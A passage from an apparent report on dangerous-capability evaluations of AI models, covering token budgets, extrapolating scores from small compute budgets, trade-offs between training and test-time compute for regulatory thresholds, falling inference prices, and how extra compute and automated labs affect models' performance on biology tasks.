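An evaluator can set a token budget for the actor named in the threshold by dividing that actor's money by the model's price per token. According to The Next Web (2026), GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In long runs, most tokens are input because the model rereads its earlier work at each step. If 90% of tokens are input, a million tokens cost $9 for input and $5 for output, or $14 in total.

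| Invented actor | Money for compute | Tokens at $14 per million |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur | $100 | 7 million |
| A funded group | $10,000 | 700 million |
| A government | $10 million | 700 billion |

A cap of 10 million tokens would cover the amateur but fall far short of the other two. The price of using a model also changes over time, and someone who steals the weights pays only for chips and electricity. For a model with public weights, the evaluator should use the lowest price likely while people are still running it.

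Time limits how much of its budget an actor can spend on a single run. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 3 billion in a year. The government in the table could afford 70 billion output tokens, so it would need more than 20 parallel runs going all year to use them. The score from many parallel runs is therefore more relevant to this government than the score from one very long run.

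Individual test runs can be inexpensive. In the March study, runs capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the Astra prices above, a run that used all 50 million tokens would cost $700. Many of AISI's runs probably ended early, and providers often charge less for text that a model rereads.

Running 100 tasks five times under each of two feedback conditions takes 1,000 runs. At a cap of 10 million tokens per run, the test could use 10 billion tokens, which would cost $140,000 at $14 per million. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring compute costs are squeezing outside testers, and that some get much less time with new models than before. Testers can save money by running every task at a moderate budget, then giving the largest budget to a random sample of the tasks that the model failed.

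Irregular proposes a different guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets, where almost every run fails, and high again at very large ones, where hopeless runs continue for too long. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point in between. With invented figures for one set of tasks:

| Cap (tokens) | Average cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
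|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 | 2% | $500 |
| 5 million | $40 | 20% | $200 |
| 20 million | $120 | 40% | $300 |
| 50 million | $250 | 45% | $556 |

The cost per success is lowest at 5 million tokens, so that budget suits modelling a criminal who attacks many targets and wants to keep costs down. A group that needs only one success can easily afford $556, so a safety test for that threat should continue past 5 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped there would report a 20% success rate for a model that can reach 45%.

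### Projecting from small budgets

In *RL for LLMs* (2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls safety evaluations "broken" because they typically cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on running a model. No tester can afford to run every model at that budget, so Brown proposes that companies measure performance at budgets they can afford and extrapolate to larger ones.

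He adds that an ability that costs $1 million to draw out today might cost $100 next year. A projection to a very large budget would therefore also give developers time to prepare for what ordinary users may soon be able to do. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, likewise calls on companies to update their safety frameworks for realistic high-compute use.

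His example is Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes as an optional setting that improves the model's problem-solving. Such a setting can change what users get from a model Google has already tested. If Google had included a capability curve and a projection in the original tests, it would already have estimated the effect of a setting that uses more compute, whether Google or an outside developer built it.

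Google has tested Deep Think both in a separate safety review and as part of a model's main safety tests. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had its own safety review, which raised a warning about CBRN weapons. In February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think and shortly afterwards released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that most of the model's safety tests, including those for CBRN, used Deep Think mode.

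The same card contains evidence against assuming that extra compute brings steady gains. In the cyber tests, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once Google DeepMind took the cost of running it into account. Even at high levels of compute, the results did not suggest greater ability.

A long projection is also very uncertain. Suppose a model scores 10% at 1 million tokens and 16% at 4 million, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. A straight line on a logarithmic scale would reach 36% at 400 million tokens. If the 6-point difference has a margin of error of 4 points, the projected score could be from 23% to 49%, even if the line really is straight.

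The curve can't stay straight forever. Brown's two budgets, $100 and $10 million, are five tenfold increases apart, so a model that started at 60% and gained 10 points with each increase would end at 110%. Results at small budgets may not show where the curve will bend. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, two models looked almost the same after ten tries, although one of them could never do half the tasks.

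Projecting from small budgets can also miss a danger. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a line through the completion rates at 1, 5 and 10 million would stay at zero. Counting how many of the 32 steps a model completed would give an earlier warning, although a model may get stuck at one step even if it does well on the others.

An older model's curve can't replace a newer model's, because newer models gain more from the same increase in compute. A model may also behave differently over a very long run than over a short one. Brown acknowledges that the only way to be sure what a model will do after a month is to run it for a month.

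AISI considers it an open question whether low-compute runs can predict the results of high-compute ones, and is working on methods. Evaluators can test a method by fitting it to scores at budgets up to 5 million tokens, predicting the scores at 50 million, and comparing the predictions with real runs on several models. A method that is usually off by 15 points on that tenfold increase should not be used to predict the effect of a 100,000-fold one.

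Brown's proposal is still better than treating a score at $100 as the model's limit, which assumes that more spending would not raise the score. The more steeply scores are still rising at the largest budget evaluators can afford, the less reason they have to conclude that the model lacks the ability. Evaluators should give a projection as a range and check it by running a few of the most important tasks at a much larger budget.

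### What developers disclose about compute

Published reports of safety tests often leave out the details needed to draw even part of a curve of score against compute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven developers' reports in July 2025. Anthropic gave pass@5 for a long virology test. OpenAI scored the most common of 32 answers to each of its multiple-choice questions on biological risk. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned no use of parallel compute, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no tests of this kind.

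The two scoring methods can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the rest of the time. Its pass@5 is 83%, but its most common answer in 32 attempts is right only about a quarter of the time. Neither method specifies a token limit for each attempt.

Some companies have since tested their models with more test-time compute. According to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also ran its biological tests on the "pro" version, because parallel compute can raise scores and the model was already close to the High threshold. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions the Deep Think setting but gives no token budget for its CBRN tests, so readers can't tell whether the model used 50,000 tokens per question or 5 million.

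Reporting is also incomplete outside biology. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources describing how developers and others had run the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 69% reported no token limit, 77% no time limit and 56% no number of runs per task. Nearly half didn't specify how many answers a model could submit.

A complete report would fit into a few lines. For an invented test of casting faults, it might read:

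The model scored 45% with up to 10 million tokens per run, counting input, reasoning and output. It had a search tool but received no feedback. We ran it five times on each task and scored its last answer. It scored 42% at 5 million tokens, so the score was still rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. One run in eight used its whole budget.

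## Whether a longer run can replace a larger model

Developers have mostly made models more capable by training them with more compute. If running a model for longer can produce the same gains, a model that falls short of a threshold might reach it without further training, and an evaluator could learn something about next year's model by running this year's for longer. How well either works depends on how much test-time compute it takes to match a given increase in training compute.

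### The exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, made the standard estimates of this trade-off for the research organisation Epoch AI, a year before reasoning models appeared. They drew curves connecting the combinations of training compute and compute per answer that give the same score. Their data included programs that play the board game Hex, which can search more moves before choosing one, and AlphaCode, a programming model that can write many solutions to a problem.

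| Type of task | Extra compute per answer | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Reasoning in steps, or tasks that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The first row excludes tasks that need specific facts or very narrow skills, which fits the later finding that test-time compute can't close gaps caused by missing information. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the third row because they had extended a curve to twice the range of their data. When AlphaCode could submit only ten solutions per problem, extra compute per answer could reduce training compute by at most a factor of ten, and this took about 28 times as much compute per answer. In Hex, the tradeoff disappeared as the programs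 approached perfect play.

Ord's rule of thumb, which draws partly on this work, is that replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 27 times the test-time compute. That falls within the range in the first row.

### A check against newer models

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the same exchange in reasoning models. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement banning training runs above 10^24 operations. He wanted to know whether running models for longer would make such a limit useless.

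He combined public test scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of four benchmarks, he sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. The averages rose with token use and then levelled off or fell, for models from every half-year he examined. When he grouped the models by training compute, the groups with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

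Ruiloba Portilla's main number comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To reach 70%, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but it makes longer runs a better substitute for training. A hundredfold increase in tokens would substitute for about a 50-fold increase in training compute, instead of about 27-fold.

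Neither figure is precise. Each training band is half an order of magnitude wide, so models in bands nominally ten times apart could differ in training compute by 3 to 30 times. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the standard training recipe, a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times as many weights, so fourteen times the tokens from the smaller model would take only about five times the compute.

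A more serious weakness is that the curves connect average scores from different models. Suppose a strong model scores 60% with 10,000 tokens and 70% with 100,000, while a weaker one scores 55% with 100,000 and 65% with a million. The best scores at the three budgets are 60%, 70% and 65%, which looks like a peak at 100,000 tokens, even though each model gained ten points when its budget rose tenfold. The effect of training compute is also hard to separate from other differences between models, since newer models may have had both more compute and better training methods.

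The plateaus come from fairly short runs too. The token counts cover a whole benchmark, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens is about 8,000 per question at most. McFadyen and colleagues allowed at least 5 million tokens per attempt. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, the method behind the largest exchange in the 2023 estimates.

His comparison of two OpenAI models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one used about nine times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark he compared. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model's score rose more.

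On harder tests, the larger model generally gained more from extra tokens than the smaller one. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that longer runs substitute for training most effectively on hard tasks, but this comparison suggests the opposite, because a small model that gains less from each extra token falls further behind. The evidence is limited because each slope comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort. A ratio of 5 could mean gains of 20 and 4 points, or of only 5 and 1.

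### What this does to rules based on training compute

Ord gives an example in which a longer run replaces a thousandfold increase in training compute. He supports it by citing OpenAI's o3, which kept improving on a set of puzzles while using up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so part of the improvement came from training.

Governments could add test-time compute to the legal limits, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including it in any measure of a model's performance. Ord sees a serious problem with a combined limit, because it would depend on how each customer used a model, while the present rules try to separate dangerous models from safe ones. He suggests a second, lower limit, for example 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long runs. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

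Ruiloba Portilla replies that performance plateaus, so the amount of training still limits what a longer run can achieve. If this holds at larger budgets, Ord's thousandfold gain is unlikely on most tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson likewise expected combinations of methods to replace only a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in training compute unless answers were easy to check.

However, a much smaller gain is enough to get around a legal limit. The EU's threshold is 10^25 training operations, so a model trained with 10^24 would match one at the threshold if a longer run improved it as much as ten times the training would. By the estimates above, that takes roughly 14 to 27 times the tokens, which many users can afford.

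Plateaus therefore support training limits only if regulators leave a margin. If they are worried about what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do, and longer runs can make up for as much as a hundredfold difference in training compute, the limit should be 10^24 operations. Tasks that software can check would need a wider margin.

Ord also describes a way to make the gains from long runs permanent. A developer runs a model for a long time to get better answers, trains a new model to give those answers directly, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way, starting with no knowledge of the game. The final version had an estimated rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves. Without search, it still scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

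The cycle may not work as well in subjects where answers are hard to check as it does in Go, where each game has a clear winner. If it did, an ability that first appeared only in expensive runs could turn up in the next model's ordinary answers. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers are building models that are cheap to run, which would help, but his data can't show whether any company is repeating the cycle.

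### What happens to the price

A long run is a threat only if someone can pay for it. Ord has argued that reinforcement learning mostly helps models use longer outputs, so users would have to pay for those outputs every time they wanted the better performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the cost of any fixed level of performance falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after a year and $500 after two.

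In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low reasoning setting. The number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly 9, but the total cost fell only about threefold because each token cost almost three times as much. An evaluator who tracked only the price per token would have wrongly concluded that reaching this score had become more expensive.

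The price of a fixed level of ability can fall while the cost of running the leading models rises. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models on those benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

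Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising costs to longer tasks. It estimates that on tasks the leading models complete successfully half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a human, and that this percentage has not risen.

The main dispute is over how to measure the fall in price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses an index covering the whole range of models on sale. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. The price per completed task could have risen or fallen, and Zhu withdrew an earlier result on it. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a much faster fall, 13-fold a year. Its estimate tracks the lowest price of reaching each level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

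Zhu's data can't be used to test Epoch AI's figure, since they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cheapest routes and use token counts measured only once. Zhu's estimate is better for measuring inflation, but Epoch AI's is better for judging misuse, because an attacker can choose the cheapest route. Epoch AI's figure may still be too fast for real projects, since distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

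The rate makes a large difference to how long a high price offers protection. Suppose a successful run costs $10,000 today, and the concern is an amateur with $100:

| Annual fall in price | Basis | Time until the run costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Lowest GPQA Diamond scores, Gundlach and colleagues | 8.7 years |
| 5-fold | Lower end of Epoch AI's February estimate | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | Upper end of that estimate | 2 years |
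| 13-fold | Epoch AI's September estimate | 1.8 years |
| 31-fold | Highest GPQA Diamond scores, Gundlach and colleagues | 1.3 years |

Ruiloba Portilla's own estimates show how unstable these rates can be. He found that the cost of running a broad set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Giving more weight to the more precise trends raised the estimate to 32,000, and then leaving out one group of models lowered it to 27.

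Much of the price decline comes from new models replacing old ones. In Zhu's data, the price of a given model fell only about 7% a year. If a dangerous ability costs $10,000 to elicit from a developer's current model, the developer should therefore expect that a different model, perhaps another company's, will be the first to show it for $100. Evaluators will need to retest as prices fall.

### An older model as a preview of the next

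Villalobos and Atkinson suggested using longer runs to anticipate abilities that will later become widely available. An evaluator could give today's model 100 times the usual compute and treat the result as a preview of its successor's abilities. This could help with safety because the evaluator would first see a dangerous ability in a model that people have already studied, while using that ability is still too expensive for most users.

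The FrontierMath figures show that a longer run can substitute for a stronger model. With nearly nine times the tokens, o4-mini matched the low-effort result that GPT-5.2 achieved eight months later. An evaluator who had run o4-mini at high effort in April would have seen that level of mathematical ability before a model could reach it with so few tokens.

A hundredfold increase in tokens probably can't make up for a full model generation. Villalobos and Atkinson put the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 100 times the training compute, not counting better methods. Replacing that much training takes about 200 times the tokens at the exchange rate from Ruiloba Portilla's corrected figure, or about 720 times by Ord's rule. The older model may stop improving long before then.

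The preview also fails when the next model differs in something that compute can't replace. The next model may have learned facts missing from the old model's training data, or had new training in how to work through long tasks. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that earlier ones could not do with any amount of test-time compute. A preview based on the Pythia models, which never solved a programming problem, would have shown none of later models' programming ability.

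Users will also run the next model for longer than its default setting. A preview of its score at that setting would therefore underestimate what it can do in use, especially since newer models have gained more from extra tokens.

Evaluators can test the method on two existing models by running the older one with 100 times the compute, running the newer one normally, and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the newer model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the older one solves 58, but both models solve only 45 of the same tasks. The preview then missed 15 tasks, a quarter of what the newer model could do, and those might include all the ones that matter for a threshold.

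If the older model completes a dangerous task with 100 times the compute, its successor will probably need less compute to do the same, so the developer should prepare safeguards before the successor finishes training. If the older model fails, the developer learns much less about the successor, which still needs its own tests.

### Openly released models

A company that serves a model from its own computers can limit the length of a run, watch for suspicious use and change the limit later. Once it publishes the weights, users choose how many tokens to generate, which tools to add and how many copies to run, so they can use more compute than the developer did in its safety test.

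If models come to rely on long runs, Ord expects open models to be less dangerous as well as less useful, because users would have to pay for the extra compute themselves. So would anyone who stole the weights of a closed model. This is a good argument about widespread use, but it is weaker for a group that needs one difficult answer, because the group can spend its whole budget on that question.

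Open models are also competitive on price. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 most of the best low- and medium-cost options on GPQA Diamond were open models, while closed models had the highest scores. The price of reaching a given score with an open model fell four- to fivefold a year on both GPQA Diamond and a set of mathematics problems.

Users can also improve the model itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some improvements made after the main training helped as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, at less than 1% of the original training cost. If such improvements are worth a factor of 5 to 20 and a hundredfold longer run is worth a factor of 25, a model trained with 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 1.25 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, above both the EU's limit and the one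 in the 2023 US order.

That is close to a worst case, because the two gains may overlap. Villalobos and Atkinson expected methods to combine fully only when they work in very different ways. A developer can measure the combined effect before release by giving the model the best available tools and further training, then testing it at several levels of test-time compute.

The developer can't withdraw the weights after release, so its test budget also has to account for later falls in the price of computation. The fast price falls in the table above depend on newer models replacing older ones, so they don't show how quickly a single model becomes cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of 30% a year for the fall in hardware costs. At that rate, $10,000 would buy nearly three times as much computation after three years, so a test meant to cover a user with that much money should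 allow about three times the tokens that $10,000 buys today.

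## What longer runs do in biology

There is little direct evidence on how longer runs affect a model's biological skills. McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest study of large token budgets, but it included no biology benchmark. The closest was HealthBench, where scores barely changed as token budgets grew. The models took that test without a search tool, so we can infer little from this about models that can look things up.

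The rest of the evidence comes from tests that compare two or three reasoning settings and from a few laboratory projects in which a model received the results of its suggestions and then made new ones.

### Scores at different levels of effort

Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) was an early comparison of 27 models on eight benchmarks. Telling a model to think step by step did little better than asking for the answer directly, but the extended reasoning built into o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually raised scores. Training probably explains the difference, since a prompt only makes an ordinary model write more. All these models are now at least 18 months old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

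Wizwand's *Biology Laboratory Reasoning on LabBench*, a third-party leaderboard, lists scores from August 2025 for models at low and high reasoning effort on LAB-Bench, the test of general laboratory research skills:

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.6% | 74.4% | 7.8 |
| o4-mini | 59.7% | 63.7% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 57.2% | 3.8 |
| o3 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 3.7 |
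| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 64.4% | 2.5 |
| o3-mini | 56.9% | 59.2% | 2.3 |

All six models improved, by 4 points on average. These figures are worth tracing to the original tests before anyone relies on them.

The effect is much larger on GeneBench-Pro, a harder test in which a model must estimate a quantity from biological data through several stages of analysis. A mistake at an early stage, such as missing a batch of bad samples, spoils the final answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer than 10% of the problems at its lowest reasoning level and 28.7% at its highest. With Pro mode also on, it solved 31.5%.

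So raising reasoning effort at least roughly tripled the score. We can't convert this into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the number of tokens used at each effort level varies from task to task.

In the same results, using more tokens did not make up for an older model's weaker training. GPT-5.2 solved around 5% of the problems, about a sixth as many as the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, although it used about one and a half times as many tokens.

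Training on biology can also raise scores without longer runs. In OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the company compares a version of its specialised biology model with the general model GPT-5.5:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench (data analysis) | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% fewer |
| MedChemBench (drug chemistry) | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% fewer |
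| LabWorkBench (laboratory protocols) | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% fewer |

The largest gain was on laboratory protocols, as we would expect if models fail there mainly because they lack knowledge. But OpenAI designed LabWorkBench using private data, so outsiders can't check how closely its questions resemble the specialised model's training data.

Developers rarely publish biology scores at several effort levels. One reason, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, is that the company tests capabilities only at maximum reasoning effort, to find an upper bound, and tests everyday safety at the lowest setting. The capability results therefore cover only one effort level, and they aren't a true upper bound, since Pro mode added 2.8 points on GeneBench-Pro.

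Suitable tests are also scarce. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), the predecessor of GeneBench-Pro, notes that most biology benchmarks test knowledge lookup, routine analysis or a single step. A model can finish such tasks quickly, so even if longer runs didn't improve scores on them, they might still help with a whole project. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 28 scientific disciplines, found that those built around laboratory or field work have far fewer resources for developing and testing reasoning models than mathematics or computer science.

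### Sorting biological work by feedback

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the subject of a task may matter less than whether the model can use extra compute to search, revise, use tools or check its own work. Biology includes tasks of all these kinds, so a single curve for "biology" would average together very different effects. A better forecast starts from how a model can check each kind of work during a run:

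| Work | How the model can check it | Time per check | Expected effect of 100 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing analysis code or robot programs | Error messages, tests and simulators | Seconds | Large |
| Analysing a sequence or designing fragments to join | Software that applies known rules | Seconds | Large, up to the limits of the rules |
| Analysing a complex set of data | Statistical checks, but no answer key | Minutes | Moderate to large |
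| Answering a question from the literature | Finding the source | Minutes | Large with search, small without |
| Advising on a protocol | An expert's opinion or an experiment | Hours to weeks | Small to moderate |
| Improving a protocol | Repeated experiments | Days to months | Depends mainly on the number of experiments |

The robot programs in ABC-Bench, the set of agent tasks described earlier, show how useful fast feedback can be. In the laboratory runs, the most common mistakes were wrong names for pieces of equipment and wrong commands for the robot's gripper. Liu and colleagues found that the model consistently corrected these mistakes in one attempt once it saw the error message. But the message could only show that the program would not run. To find out whether the robot had joined the DNA correctly, the researchers had to grow bacteria and sequence the result.

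Data analysis falls between code and protocol advice. A model can check whether its program runs and whether the results look plausible, but plausible results may still be wrong. Evaluators have a similar problem, because they may not know the right answer when the data are real. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* gives the example of BixBench, which compares a model's answer with one scientist's conclusions. Those conclusions depend partly on the scientist's choice of methods, so a model that used a longer run to find a better method could lose marks.

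*GeneBench-Pro* avoids this by using simulated data. The researchers know the correct answer because they built it into the data, but the model doesn't see it. The rise from under 10% to 28.7% therefore happened without access to the answers. McFadyen and colleagues, by contrast, measured gains when they told models whether each submission was correct.

On literature questions, a model given a longer run can read and compare more papers. That closes the gap only if someone has published the answer. Scientists seldom publish the details of failed attempts, which a novice often needs when an experiment fails.

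Protocol advice is the hardest to check. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says in Briefly's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks show how AI can accelerate scientific discovery* that designing the best experiment has no right answer, and that a solution is hard to generate and "also really hard to verify".

The effort scores fit this forecast loosely. The gain from higher effort was large on GeneBench-Pro, where models could run code and examine the data, and small on LAB-Bench, where they mostly chose between written answers. But the models tested on LAB-Bench are about a year older, and newer models tend to gain more from extra compute. Moving from low to high effort also doesn't increase tokens by the same amount in different models.

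A cleaner test would keep the model, token budgets and problems the same and change only the feedback. For example, an evaluator could write 100 problems about faulty programs for a laboratory robot. In one condition the model would submit a corrected program without running it, and in the other it could test the program in a simulator first. If 100 times the tokens raised the score by 5 points in the first condition and 40 in the second, fast feedback would explain most of the gain in the second. The evaluator could then expect a gain closer to 5 points for protocol advice that nobody can simulate.

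### Experiments as a slow verifier

An experiment can check protocol advice as a unit test checks code, but far more slowly. A model can write and test 100 short programs in minutes. If an experiment takes three days and a laboratory can run ten at a time, 100 experiments take a month.

Suppose a baker wants a reliable sourdough recipe and asks a model for suggestions. Each test loaf takes three days, and her kitchen has room for ten at a time. If each suggestion has an independent 2% chance of working, testing 100 of them takes 30 days and gives her an 87% chance of at least one success.

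She can do better if the model learns from each batch. Say the chance of success per loaf is 2% in the first batch and rises by one percentage point with each batch. Her chance of at least one success then reaches 87% after five batches, or 15 days. With room for 100 loaves, she could reach 87% in three days, but she would use twice as many loaves because the model would have to make all its suggestions before any results came in.

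As with the bell castings, extra tokens can improve the next suggestion but can't speed up the test.

Experiments can also give wrong answers. A good recipe may fail because the kitchen was cold, and a bad one may succeed once by luck. The baker can repeat each test, but if she bakes every recipe three times, she can try only a third as many.

### GPT-5 and a DNA copying procedure

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the clearest example of a model learning from experiments. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve cloning, a routine way of copying DNA. They used a harmless gene that makes a fluorescent protein. In cloning, scientists join the gene to a ring of carrier DNA, then put the product into bacteria, which copy it. They measured success by the number of correct copies from a fixed amount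 of starting DNA.

GPT-5 proposed changes, and scientists carried them out and uploaded the results one or two days later. The prompts were standardized, and the scientists gave no advice beyond answering questions about the task. For the joining stage, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants in each of five rounds, 44 in total, and received the best results before each new round. For the second stage, it proposed 13 variants in a single round, and the scientists kept the best.

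Together, the changes made the procedure 79 times as efficient. The five rounds on the joining stage produced only a 2.6-fold gain. The single round on the second stage produced a 36-fold gain by simply concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying 13 ideas at once and picking the best, which is repeated sampling with a laboratory as the verifier. This result is weak evidence that a model gets much better by learning over many rounds.

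The project also shows how a noisy verifier can produce false successes. The scientists measured each of the 44 variants only once in the first screen, so a few false successes were likely. When they retested the eight best joining variants, many did worse than before. OpenAI thinks one family of variants gave erratic results, so one misleadingly high measurement could advance the whole family to the next round. The final gains are more reliable because the scientists repeated those experiments three times.

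OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust. The company also thinks its fixed prompts kept GPT-5 looking for new ideas when it should have refined good ones. The results don't compare GPT-5 with a biologist or a simple search program given the same 57 tests, so we don't know how much of the gain depended on GPT-5's reasoning.

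Red Queen Bio and a robotics company, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that follows cloning instructions written in plain English. The robot ran the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early variants. The variant was 2.13 times as efficient as the standard procedure when the robot ran them and 2.39 times when people did, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did with either procedure. The robot would be a poor way to make the material, but it can serve as a verifier, which only needs to show which procedure works better.

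### Thousands of experiments at Ginkgo

A second project gave GPT-5 far more experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting it to a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that people operate through software, owned by the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply with cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones.

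GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate holding 78 different mixtures in four copies. Robots combined the ingredients, kept the mixtures warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly they glowed. The results then went back to GPT-5. After six rounds in six months, the best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and its yield was 27% higher.

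The researchers changed several things along the way:

| Round | Plates | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Adjusted the stock solutions so that the robots measured them more accurately |
| 1 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the results of the first round |
| 2 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; added internet access, a computer, more detailed data and the paper describing the previous record |
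| 4 | 62 | Little |
| 5 | 128 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning with a checklist written by experts |

Performance jumped in round 3, when new information, tools and materials arrived together. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, or how far GPT-5 would have got with more rounds alone. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also warns against crediting the whole gain to AI. GPT-5 did contribute some ideas, since it asked for several ingredients that were important to the previous record before it saw the paper.

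The project also tested whether a language model can replace the experiment as a verifier. In the first three rounds, a second model, acting as a senior scientist, graded the designs. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling in rounds 3 and 4, when the researchers stopped grading. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the grades identified better designs. If they didn't, using 100 times as many tokens to write and grade designs would have produced more designs but no better way to choose among them.

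Ordinary software was more dependable at a narrower task, rejecting designs that the robots could not carry out. The researchers had GPT-5 write twice as many designs as they needed because some failed this check. Only 2 of the 480 plates they ran had basic flaws. In one, a unit conversion error filled every well with only two sugars, which cannot make a protein. That design passed the check because the robots could carry it out.

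Even the experiment was an imperfect verifier, because mixtures performed differently in the small wells than in the test tubes used for the final measurements. Of the six best mixtures, the cheapest in test tubes had the lowest yield in the small wells. An automated screen can therefore reject the mixture that would have worked best in the format someone wants to use.

The gains may not carry over to other proteins. When the researchers used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only 6 showed up on a standard laboratory test. The experiments also relied on Ginkgo's staff, who wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says laboratory work still involves practical details that need experienced operators.

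### Whether automation closes the physical gap

An information-limited gap can become a compute-limited one if the model can get the missing facts. An automated laboratory can supply facts that nobody has published, such as which of 78 mixtures gives the most protein. It can also do some of the manual work that novices struggled with in the 2025 laboratory trial. If a model could order any experiment and get a reliable result, many failures that now look like gaps in knowledge would depend on how long someone was willing to keep trying.

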